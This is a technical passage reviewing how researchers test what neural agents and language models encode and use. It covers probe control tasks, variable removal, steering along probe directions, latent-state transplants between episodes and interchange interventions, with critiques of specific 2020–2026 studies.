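The larger probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, because the same probe reaches 92.8% on labels unrelated to grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, a popular way to regularize such networks, didn't reliably help.

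Control accuracy also depends on the representation. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions for this reason the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but its other tests suggested the opposite.

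In an agent, the time step can play the role of the word. Breakout's score only rises during a game, so a probe could predict it fairly well from information about how long the game has lasted. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by using the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's average success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the second control, so they use more than the position.

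### Ball, paddle and score

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each screen into 16 discrete codes, and a transformer predicts the codes that follow. DIAMOND generates the next screen by diffusion, removing noise from an image in steps, with a network that narrows to a bottleneck and widens again. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game, took the labels from the console's memory, and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Zhang doesn't state whether frames from one episode could fall into different fifths.

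The table gives the R² for Breakout at the best layer of each model.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, neural network probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
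| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, neural network probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score are the least informative in the table, because a linear probe on raw pixels already reaches about 0.999 for both. The models needed only to preserve information that was already easy to read from the input. Only the ball results suggest that the models made a variable easier to read.

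Even there, the raw-pixel control is weaker than it looks. While the ball is in the empty part of the screen, its horizontal position is close to a sum of pixels weighted by column, which a linear probe could in principle compute. But a 64 × 64 screen gives the probe 4,096 inputs, or three times as many in colour, and each fold has only 8,000 training frames, so the R² of −1.31 looks like overfitting. A stronger penalty on the weights, or a small convolutional network on the pixels, would make a fairer comparison. The other controls are also far below zero, so it is safer to judge the ball results against 0 than against the controls.

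The layer-by-layer results help show which module encodes the ball's position. The IRIS encoder, which comes before the transformer, already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer's best layer raises this to 0.85. The position is therefore present at the interface between the encoder and the dynamics model, but this is little evidence of how well the dynamics model captures change over time. Zhang acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss what the transformer computes over time. The ball's velocity would be a more informative target, as velocities were in the tests by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider.

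Results from DIAMOND show that a failed linear probe can be misleading. In one layer after the bottleneck, a linear probe's R² for the ball's horizontal position is −0.27, while a neural network probe's is 0.91. A study using only linear probes might have concluded that DIAMOND loses the ball's position there, just before drawing the ball. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes reach 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

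### Variables that the agent never sees

Breakout's ball is on the screen. An opponent's cards are not, so perfect decoding is the wrong standard for them. The best prediction of y from the agent's history H is the conditional average E[y | H], and no probe can be expected to exceed

R²_max = Var(E[y | H]) / Var(y).

If the hidden variable is independent of everything the agent has seen, this ceiling is 0, and a score of 0 does not indicate a fault in the agent.

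Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, trained versions of MuZero on Skyjo, a card game in which players try to finish with a low total and most cards start face down. One version, SkyNet, also learned to predict the winner and the final ranking. It adjusts its latent state by adding information about whose perspective to take, and its prediction heads use this adjusted latent. Haile then fitted linear probes to latents from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. The probes predicted the number of face-down cards with an R² of 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the latent, and the sum of the visible cards with an R² of 0.36 to 0.54. Neither ordinary MuZero's latent nor SkyNet's unadjusted latent gave a positive R² for both the sum of a player's own hidden cards and the sum of the opponent's. SkyNet's adjusted latent gave 0.076 for the player's own and 0.168 for the opponent's. Haile interprets these scores as traces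 of hidden information that the ordinary agent discards.

That reading is doubtful because the number of face-down cards is visible, and more of them mean a higher hidden total. Given the composition of the deck, a card is worth 5.07 points on average, with a variance of 17.9. Suppose a player's number of face-down cards were uniformly distributed from 0 to 10, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 10. The count alone would then explain 5.07² · 10 ≈ 257 units of the variance in the hidden total and leave about 17.9 · 5 ≈ 89 unexplained, for an R² of 0.74. The real figure depends on how the counts varied in the recorded games, but a predictor that only counts cards could easily reach 0.076 or 0.168.

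The negative scores are also puzzling, because a latent that reveals the count should give a rough estimate of the total. The probes may have overfitted. Each latent has 512 numbers, and the 150 games contain far fewer independent deals than their 44,179 steps, because hidden cards stay in place for many decisions. Haile's comparison therefore doesn't settle whether either agent forms beliefs about hidden cards.

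Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, included a baseline of observable features. Language models played repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed but hidden probability. Linear probes on the models' hidden states predicted these probabilities, the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), and which of two described types the opponent was. The baseline, trained for Llama 3.1 70B, was a linear predictor of the same targets from the payoffs, past actions and round number, plus the type descriptions where these mattered.

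This baseline nearly matched the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past actions. For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, the baseline stayed at chance while the probe scored well above it. These two variables are nonlinear functions of the prompt, so a linear probe could not have computed them from faithfully stored observations, and Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the language model computed them. An untrained network would be a useful second baseline, since random layers also produce nonlinear combinations of their input.

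Linear probes were less accurate when identifying the opponent's type took more steps of inference. A probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, which makes it less likely that the information was present but encoded nonlinearly.

### Removing a variable

To get from content to use, one can delete the variable from the latent and see whether behaviour suffers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this to language models with a method called iterative nullspace projection. The experimenter trains a linear classifier with weights w, removes its direction from the latent,

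z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w,

trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no linear classifier beats chance. The network then continues from the altered latent. If its predictions get worse, it may have been using the variable.

When deleting a variable hurts performance, the model may have been using something else in the deleted directions. Each round of deletion removes another dimension, so erasing a variable that takes many rounds can also remove a lot of unrelated information. The natural control is to delete the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) ran this control and found that in two of three cases random deletion hurt the main task more than targeted deletion did. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise removal methods, passed the control in all three cases. They also did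 better on a second check, which supplies the deleted variable again as explicit input to see whether performance recovers, as it should if losing that variable caused the damage.

Linear removal, like a linear probe, misses information that only a nonlinear classifier can decode. In the corridor agent that stores the turn and the layout, no linear classifier can find the key's colour, so the method would stop before deleting anything, and the product of the two coordinates would still fully determine the colour.

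### Pushing a latent along a probe's direction

A linear probe's weights also define a direction in which to push the latent, z′ = z + αŵ, where ŵ is the weight vector w scaled to length 1 and α is the size of the push. Zhang pushed the hidden states in layer 5 of IRIS's transformer along the directions for the ball and the paddle in Breakout. The KL divergence between the original and new probabilities of the predicted codes grew with |α|, with a correlation of about 0.97 for each direction. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

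Zhang doesn't report pushes in random directions, and without them the correlation is hardly evidence of use. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately

½ α² ŵᵀFŵ,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. This grows with α² in every direction to which the output is at all sensitive. If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between |α| and α² is itself about 0.97. A random direction would therefore be expected to produce the same correlation as the ball's direction. The divergences were small enough for this approximation to be plausible, at 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle with α = 40.

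The size of the effect could still be informative if pushing the latents along the ball's direction changed the output much more than pushing them along random directions. The random directions should be ones along which the latents naturally vary about as much as they do along the ball's direction, since a push of 40 may be ordinary in one direction and far outside the training data in another. Zhang interprets the sixteenfold difference between paddle and ball to mean that the model relies more on the paddle, but differences in natural variation could also contribute.

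KL divergence also doesn't show what changed in the output. A push towards "ball further right" should make IRIS draw the ball further right, and the opposite push should move it left. A model that instead garbled the score display after both pushes could produce the same divergences.

Editing a latent along a probe's weights can change variables other than the one the probe reads. Suppose a latent has two coordinates, x + n and n, where x is the ball's position and n is an unrelated variable. A linear probe can read x exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the latent raises the encoded x by 2, but it also lowers n by 1. Adding a multiple of (1, 0) changes x alone.

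Scoring a push with the probe that supplied its direction is also circular. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) trained a probe on the video model VideoMAE to distinguish physically possible scenes from impossible ones, such as objects passing through each other. The probe was right 70.1% of the time at layer 5. Pushing layer 5's activations along the probe's weight vector w by α = 5 raised the probe's average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.000, and the opposite push lowered it to about 0. But a push changes the probe's logit by α‖w‖ whatever the rest of the network does, so a large enough push must succeed by this measure.

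Alam also reports that the same push had no effect at layers 6 to 11, and takes this to show that the model represents physics in the earlier layers. But Alam still measured the effect with the probe at layer 5, which reads activations computed before those later layers, so pushing the later layers could not have changed the result. A real test would have measured the effect on a prediction that VideoMAE makes downstream of the push.

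Sobotka and colleagues used a more demanding test. They pushed a language model's hidden state towards a different belief about its opponent and compared the resulting action probabilities with those the model produced when that belief was true. In the repeated games, pushing brought the first set of probabilities closer to the second in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For one model in a poker game, the rate was about 50%.

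The weak effect fits another of their results. A player who chose the best action according to the decoded belief would have earned more than the language model did in about 95% of the repeated games. This is clear evidence that the network doesn't fully use the information it encodes, because the comparison requires no intervention and so doesn't depend on having found the right direction to push. The weak response to pushing is harder to interpret because, as Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge, the probe's direction may be only part of a richer representation that the model relies on.

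### Completeness and selectivity

Before reading anything into a change in behaviour, an experimenter should check that the edit did what it was meant to do. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure this with validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the edit. Completeness is the degree to which the edit changed the target variable, and selectivity is the degree to which it left other variables alone. (This selectivity has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's.)

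Their test case is the language model BERT filling the gap in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should agree with "boy" and ignore "keys". An edit tries to change the encoded number of the subject from singular to plural. Let δ be the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Then

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

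selectivity = 1 − δ(Q_after, Q_before) / m,

where P is the validation probe's output for the subject, Q is its counterpart for the other noun, and m is the largest shift that Q could have undergone. Suppose that after the edit the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 0.9. If the probability that "keys" is plural has meanwhile dropped from 0.95 to 0.57, selectivity is 1 − 0.38/0.95 = 0.6. Canby and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean called reliability, here 0.72. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has low completeness, so it gets a low score.

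Removal is complete when a validation probe gives every value the same probability. Removal methods were less complete and less reliable in every layer than methods that write in a different value. No method was reliable in all layers. Linear edits worked better in late layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's answers, so a weak behavioural effect may mean that the edit was poor, not that the network ignores the variable. However, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that the more powerful an intervention is, the harder it becomes to tell whether a behavioural effect shows use of the target variable or unintended damage to something else.

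*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to newer language models and reports perfect completeness for its own method, though an older method was more selective on one of the paper's sentence sets. These scores cover only variables that have a trained validation probe. Canby and colleagues checked one non-target variable, but a game has many more.

For IRIS, the corresponding check would need a second set of probes trained on separate episodes. After a push meant to move the ball to the right, their outputs should show a new horizontal position, with the ball's height, the paddle and the score unchanged. If the next screen IRIS generates shows the ball in the new place, and matched random pushes don't move it, that would be good evidence that IRIS uses the encoded position, at least for one step of prediction.

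## Moving a whole latent state from one episode to another

Pushing a latent along a probe's direction can leave part of the target variable in place or change other variables by accident. A transplant avoids the search for a direction by copying the entire latent state from another episode. The experimenter pauses one run, the recipient, at step t and overwrites its latent with z_t^D, which the same network produced in another run, the donor. The recipient then continues from

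z_t ← z_t^D

z_{t+1} = U(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t),

where U is the agent's recurrent update and o_{t+1} comes from the recipient's own environment. A transplant moves every variable in the latent at once, so it can show that the latent matters to later behaviour, but not which variable in it does.

### Equal-state and different-state swaps

A sufficient Markov state makes the rest of the past irrelevant, which suggests two tests.

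In an equal-state swap, the donor and recipient runs have reached the same state through different histories. If the agent's behaviour depends on the past only through that state, the transplant shouldn't change how the agent behaves. Under partial observability, the two runs must have the same belief state as well as the same environment state. For example, two agents may be in identical corridors but should act differently if only one has seen the key.

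In a different-state swap, the donor's and recipient's histories have led to different states, so every part of the recipient's later behaviour that depends on the past should follow the donor. That behaviour should be compared with what the agent would do after the donor's history followed by the recipient's observations. The donor's recorded actions are a poor standard because the donor's later observations were different.

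Both swaps are necessary because a latent that never changes passes every equal-state swap but fails every different-state swap. A latent that records the full history contains all the information the policy needs, but the policy could react to irrelevant details in it, such as the order of earlier steps, and fail an equal-state swap. Such a failure therefore doesn't show that the latent lacks information.

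To run both swaps on the corridor agent, suppose it can step backwards as well as forwards and can see when it has reached the doors. The sequences forward-back-forward-forward-forward and forward-forward-forward-back-forward leave it three cells from the start after five steps. Runs of these two sequences with the same key and layout make an equal-state pair. Two runs with the same route and layout but different keys make a different-state pair. The table shows what a successful agent should do, averaged over recipients with red and blue keys.

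| Latent written into the recipient | Door it should open | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | matches the recipient's key | 1 |
| Same key, different route | matches the recipient's key | 1 |
| Other key, same route | matches the donor's key | 0 |
| Random donor | matches the donor's key | 0.5 |
| Reset state | doesn't depend on either key | 0.5 |

The donor and recipient should be at the same time step, because the latent may encode the step count, and a recipient with the wrong count could turn too early. Their current observations should also match, so that a change in the next action can't come from what the agent sees. Matching also keeps the network from receiving a combination of memory and observation that never occurs in normal play. In the corridor, this means using the same layout, although swapping between layouts could help distinguish an agent that stores the colour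 from one that stores the turn. Both runs should use the same random seeds for the environment's chance events and for sampling actions.

The first control is a self-transplant, which writes the recipient's own latent back. Like a sham substitution, it should change nothing when the seeds are fixed. A reset replaces the latent with the agent's latent from the start of an episode. It shows how the agent acts without its past, but it erases the step count along with the key. A randomly chosen donor shows how much disruption a latent from another episode causes. In the corridor, a reset and a random donor both reduce the average reward to 0.5, so the experimenter should also record which door the agent opens. The door matches a random donor's key every time, but after a reset it matches a given donor's key only half the time.

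### When the wiring guarantees the result

Suppose the latent is the only path by which the past can reach the later modules. All later actions are then a fixed function

(a_t, a_{t+1}, …) = F(z_t, o_{t+1}, o_{t+2}, …, ξ),

where ξ stands for the random draws. If the recipient gets the donor's latent, the donor's later observations and the same draws, F has to return the donor's actions. This is true whatever the latent means. A recurrent network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would pass with 100% agreement. For the same reason, nothing follows from seeing the recipient copy the donor's very next action when the policy computes that action from z_t alone.

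A transplant becomes informative when information about the past can also reach later modules without passing through the latent. The agent may keep a buffer of recent observations or a transformer's cache of keys and values from earlier positions, and the current observation can also carry traces of the past. If the experimenter replaces only the latent, the degree to which behaviour follows the donor episode shows how much the later modules rely on the latent.

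Even without another route, a transplant can be informative if the experimenter scores behaviour against the true environment. Suppose the donor is north of a hidden key and the recipient is south of it. A latent that stores the key's location should send the recipient north to the key, while one that stores only "keep walking south" would send it away. The wiring makes the recipient follow the latent in both cases, so the informative measure is whether it reaches the key.

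When the latent is the sole path, an equal-state swap still isn't trivial, because the two latents may differ. But in that setting it adds nothing to a direct comparison, in which the experimenter feeds both runs the same later observations and checks whether they act alike.

### Sole carrier, policy and prediction

Researchers can draw three different conclusions from a successful transplant, and the evidence they need for each is different.

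A latent is the *sole carrier* of the past if no other path brings past information to the later modules. One can test this by writing the same latent into many recipient episodes, giving them all the same later observations, and checking that their actions are identical.

A latent is *sufficient for a policy* if the policy's actions depend on the past only through the latent and whatever the agent observes later. If the latent is the sole carrier of information from the past, it is sufficient for the agent's own policy, because the past can't affect the agent's actions any other way. It may still be insufficient for a better policy, such as that of an expert the agent is trying to imitate. A latent can also be sufficient without being the sole carrier, if a buffer holds a second copy of the same information.

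It is *sufficient for prediction* if it is a sufficient Markov state.

When a policy takes a shortcut, a latent can be sufficient for the policy but not for prediction. Suppose half of all corridors are icy, and the agent sees at the start whether its corridor is. On ice, each step forward fails with probability 1/2. Walking forward until the doors come into view is the best policy on either floor, so the agent can forget the floor type and still open the right door every time. But a predictor with only the latent must give the first step a 75% chance of succeeding, while one with the full history gives 100% on a dry floor and 50% on ice. The average uncertainty about the outcome is 0.81 bits with the latent and 0.5 bits with the history, so forgetting the floor type loses 0.31 bits.

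Transplanting the latent between icy and dry corridors with the same key wouldn't change this agent's behaviour, so a test that records only actions can't detect the missing variable. Finding it requires training one model to predict the next observation from the latent and another to predict it from the full history, then comparing their predictions.

### How little a policy needs to store

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, calculate the smallest memory that can reproduce a given expert. They call two histories compatible if the current observation and the expert's current behaviour are the same in both, and if they remain compatible after every continuation that could follow both of them. When compatibility is transitive, so that two histories compatible with a third are always compatible with each other, it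 sorts histories into classes Γ_t, and the minimum is

R_t = H(Γ_t | O_t),

the uncertainty about the class that remains once the current observation O_t is known. If a later observation will reveal a difference between two histories before the expert needs it, they share no continuation past that point, so memory doesn't have to hold the difference. In the icy corridor, the sign is always visible, so behaviour requires 1 bit for the key. Prediction requires a second bit for the floor.

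In one task, a robot arm receives two binary cues, one for where to grasp an object and one for where to place it, and then waits. During the wait, the expert's action depends on neither cue, but the policy must retain both, which takes 2 bits of memory. It needs only 1 bit after the grasp and none after the placement.

In another task, a real counterpart to the icy corridor, an arm grasps an object that has one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changes how the arm moves but never what the expert does. Identifying it would take 9 bits. Li and colleagues trained policies whose only memory was one of 16 codes, rewritten at every step. During the grasp, the code held at most 0.04 bits about the mass, and the policies succeeded in 91% to 99% of trials. When they also trained the same kind of memory to identify the mass, it held between 2.25 and 8.71 bits. The small memory is therefore enough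 for the expert's policy, even though it omits a variable that affects the dynamics.

Their measurements also show that a second carrier can be easy to miss. In the task with two cues, a discrete readout from a GRU, a standard recurrent network, contained only 1.06 of the 2 bits that the policy needed, and the GRU's continuous state carried the rest. A robot can also store a cue in its pose, for instance by leaning to one side while it waits. Transplanting its internal memory would leave that cue in place, which is another reason to match the current observations of donor and recipient.

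A task can require little memory even when the delay is long. In the passive T-maze, a standard memory test that resembles the corridor task, a cue at the first step determines the correct turn at the far end. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) reports that an agent that learns which observations to keep can solve a maze of any length with two stored observations, whereas an agent that stacks its most recent frames needs 16 of them at length 16. Learning to use so little memory can still be hard. On a benchmark whose memory requirement doesn't grow with the delay, none of Li and colleagues' 32 runs that had to carry two or three bits over 100 steps met their criteria for success.

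### Equal states in trained networks

Trained networks often store more than they need. For example, a network might predict flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely beforehand. After heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads, the chance that the next flip is heads is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5. The prediction depends only on the number of heads and tails, so the two sequences form an equal-state pair. An optimal predictor can have the same internal state after both, but a recurrent network may have a different latent after each.

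Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, studied networks trained on ten prediction tasks of this kind and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. For each task they could calculate the Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of its observations. They trained a network φ to translate the states of one agent into those of the other. For an exact translation from agent N to agent M,

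φ(U_N(s, x)) = U_M(φ(s), x) and y_N(s, x) = y_M(φ(s), x)

for every state s of N that can arise and every input x, where U is an agent's update and y its output. The first equation is the commuting condition again, this time applied to two agents instead of an agent and its environment.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Translating their latents into optimal states produced nearly the right outputs, but translating optimal states into latents often produced outputs that were noticeably wrong. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks distinguish histories that the optimal agent merges. If so, no function can translate the optimal agent's single state for "two heads, one tail" into two different latents.

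The networks could still pass an equal-state swap. A translation trained to minimise squared error tends to produce an average of the two latents, and that average may give an output that neither latent would. A swap instead inserts a latent that the network computed. Since the predictions were close to optimal for both orders of the coin flips, exchanging the latents should change the predictions little.

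Mikulik and colleagues also found that, in the bandit tasks, the latents of untrained networks often matched the optimal states about as well as those of trained ones. They attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large random network tends to give every history its own latent, so a flexible translator can compute the optimal state from it. Matching states is therefore not enough, and the outputs have to match as well. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) uses the same two-way translation and reports that modules trained to make predictions bring an agent's states closer to the optimal ones in a bandit task.

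### Transplanting a summary

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a different-state swap in a trained agent. The agent, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), is a transformer with two kinds of memory. A buffer holds up to the last 32 steps exactly, and a summary of four vectors, 1,024 numbers in all, holds what the agent has kept from earlier steps. When the buffer is full, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then empties the buffer.

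In the game Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has 500 steps in an 8 × 8 room with a hidden key and a hidden door. It sees its own position but not theirs. After each attempt it starts again in the same room, so it helps to remember where the key and door are. RSM opened an average of 29.1 doors, while a version trained without a lasting summary opened 2.0.

Just before step 257, Wang and colleagues replaced each agent's summary with one from an agent in a different room. The buffer was empty then, so the summary was the only internal record of earlier attempts, and any influence of those attempts had to come from the donor. The wiring didn't guarantee that recipients would act on the donor's key location, but on their next attempt they walked to the cell where the donor's key had been far more often than agents with their own summary or a cleared one. They also opened fewer doors than the cleared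 agents for the rest of the game, even though the summary was rewritten about seven more times.

The other transplant used CountRecall. In this game the agent sees 104 cards from four categories, one at a time, and has to say how many cards of a given category it has seen. After the transplant, the recipient's answers matched the counts that the donor's summary implied. If the donor had seen 20 cards of one category and the recipient 14, and two more then appeared, a recipient following the donor would answer 22 instead of 16. At the next rewrite, the answers moved away from the donor's counts and partly towards the correct ones.

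Wang and colleagues note that the early cards never reappear, so rewards are the agent's only new evidence about the early counts. This may also explain why the false memory faded sooner in CountRecall than in Key-to-Door. The agent gets feedback on every answer in CountRecall, whereas an agent that searches the wrong place in Key-to-Door may go a long time without a reward.

Something similar happened without a transplant when the room changed every 500 steps and RSM kept its memory, so that it began each new room with a summary of the old one. RSM opened at least one door in 34% of the later rooms, while the version without a lasting summary did so in 72%. But when RSM found a door, it could return to it, and it averaged 9.4 doors per room, compared with 1.9 for the other version. Wang and colleagues think that old information biased the search, though this comparison doesn't identify which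 information.

They also ran a reset control, clearing the trained agent's summary every time the buffer emptied. In CountRecall, the intact agent reached 98.9% accuracy and an agent trained without a lasting summary reached 68.0%. The reset agent scored well below 68.0%. A reset therefore measures how much a trained agent depends on its memory, and it can overstate how much memory the task requires, because the agent never learned to work without it.

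Between rewrites, both the summary and the buffer can influence a decision. To compare their influence, Wang and colleagues blocked the policy's attention to one or the other without changing the contents of either. Blocking the earlier steps in the buffer reduced performance about as much as blocking the summary, so the policy does not rely on the summary alone during play.

### Swapping steps of latent reasoning

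Some language models reason in a series of internal vectors before they give an answer, instead of writing out their steps in words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI, in a small three-layer transformer. They gave it three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and trained it to compute

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50),

where s₃ is the answer. The model reads the numbers, then a marker that starts the reasoning, and produces six latent vectors before it reaches the position where it answers.

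For example, with inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 16. With 2, 4 and 5, s₂ is 9 and the answer is 46. Suppose the experimenter copies the activations at one position from the second run into the first. If that position determines the s₂ the model uses, the answer should change from 16 to 46. Both runs have the same x₃, so a change in the answer can't come from the last input.

Liang and Pan found that such swaps changed the answer mainly at the start marker and the first two latent steps, and that the effect quickly disappeared at later steps. In a related experiment, they changed x₂ so that the model answered wrongly, then restored the activations from the correct run at a single position. Restoring them at the start marker, after the second layer, corrected every answer. Restoring them at the first latent step corrected about 80%, and at the second about 70% in the earlier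 layers. Restoring them at the third step or later corrected none.

The late steps do contain s₂. Liang and Pan could decode it at all six, with an average probability between 0.359 and 0.709. The model also seems able to use at least some of the late steps. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the two markers around the reasoning and to all the latent steps, accuracy fell to 3.8%. They then restored access to one position at a time. Any one of the first four latent steps recovered most of the accuracy, including the third and fourth, where restoring activations had corrected nothing.

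Redundancy could reconcile these results. A swap at the start marker changes the input to every later step, so all the copies of s₂ change together. A swap at the fourth step doesn't change the copies at the first three steps, and the answer position can still read them. A late swap that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores that step. Swapping all the later steps at once, and then all the earlier ones, would be a better test.

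The latent steps carry the intermediate result to the answer, but the last input, x₃, gets there by a different route. When Liang and Pan corrupted x₃, restoring the latent steps corrected no answers, while restoring the answer position after the second layer corrected all of them. Several attention heads at that position attend directly to x₃.

For calculations with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results could be decoded from the latent vectors. Liang and Pan connect this to the arithmetic. Modulo 50, different histories can lead to the same state. For example, 3 and 8 both lead to 31 when the next input is 10, and the earlier steps no longer matter if both calculations continue with the same inputs. Those two calculations form an equal-state pair. With a prime modulus, multiplying by a nonzero number never merges two states, so the whole history continues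 to matter. The model was less accurate with prime moduli, and the intermediate results were harder or impossible to decode.

### Giving a navigator's memory to a second agent

A memory can be useful to an agent other than the one that made it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in computer models of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, from which they tracked their position and direction, and they had to infer walls from failed attempts to move. Their memory was the state of a recurrent network, which consisted of 3,072 numbers and started empty in each episode.

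The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never encountered. They scored 62.9 for path efficiency, where a failure counts as 0 and a shortest path as 100. To see how far back the memory reached, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it from only the last k observations. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, a span in which the agent travelled 89 metres on average.

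When the first agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent at the original starting point and sent that agent to the same goal. The second agent scored 85.0. It followed walls less often and cut out the first agent's detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% of the first agent's paths contained at least one loop, and loops lasted 101 steps on average.

The gap of 22.1 points overstates the value of the memory, because Wijmans and colleagues tested the second agent only in episodes that the first had completed. Leaving out the failures would by itself raise the first agent's score to about 66. A fairer comparison is with second agents that received either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. The real memory improved efficiency by 13 points and success by 4 over both.

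The untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one. According to Mikulik and colleagues, random networks can retain much of their input, so the memory may still have contained the path in a form that the second agent couldn't learn to use. Training the first agent to navigate made its memory of the house easier for another agent to use.

The second agent has the same architecture as the first, but Wijmans and colleagues trained it separately to use the memories it receives. It is therefore partly a probe. It shows that the memory contains information about the house that helps with navigation, but not that the first agent uses that information in the same way. A frozen copy of the first agent would test use more strictly, but it might stop immediately because the first agent had just decided that it was at the goal.

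The second agent did equally well when it began at the goal and had to find its way back to the start. A stored list of the first agent's moves would not directly give the return route, and retracing those moves would repeat the detours. The result, scored against the real layout of the house, fits a memory of where the agent can walk. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a network to decode the first agent's earlier positions, it made larger errors for positions on detours. The memory had therefore lost part of the path that produced it, though it was still good enough for finding an efficient route.

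## Swapping one variable at a time and comparing with a causal model

A transplant moves the key's colour, the step count and everything else in the latent state together. To test a claim about one variable, an experimenter can use an interchange intervention, which copies only the part of the latent state believed to hold that variable and leaves the rest of the recipient's state unchanged. The experimenter then compares the result with the prediction of an explicit causal model of how the network is supposed to get from its input to its output.

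### The procedure

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it adds x and y first and then adds z to the result. Testing this takes six steps:

1. State a high-level model, which is a causal model with named variables. Here it has an intermediate variable S = x + y and an output S + z.
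2. Choose an alignment, which assigns each variable of the high-level model to a part of the network's latent state. For S, this could be one layer's activations at one position.
3. Run the network on a donor input, such as 4, 5, 6, and save the aligned part.
4. Run the network on a recipient input, such as 1, 2, 3. Overwrite the aligned part with the donor's and let the rest of the computation continue.
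5. Make the same swap in the high-level model. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the output should be 12.
6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

If the network doesn't answer 12, its answer may suggest a better hypothesis. An answer of 15, the donor's total, would suggest that the copied part holds the whole sum. An answer of 6 would suggest that the part has no influence, and an answer of 9 would fit the part holding only one of the first two numbers.

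The share of swaps after which the two outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy,

IIA = (1/|P|) Σ 1[N_d(r) = H_d(r)].

The sum runs over a set P of pairs, each with a donor d and a recipient r. N_d(r) is the network's output for r after the swap, H_d(r) is the high-level model's output after the same swap, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

A network can be right on every input and still have an imperfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that outputs "true" only if both of its input values are true. According to the high-level model, each of its two hidden neurons holds one of these values. Swapping each neuron across all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 swaps, and 6 of them produce the wrong answer, so the IIA is 81.25%.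 The errors occur because each neuron also depends slightly on the other value. This does no harm in normal use, but it can change the answer when a swap combines neurons from different runs.

### Constructive abstraction

A high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate part of the network and interventions have matching effects in both. Formally,

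τ(N_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

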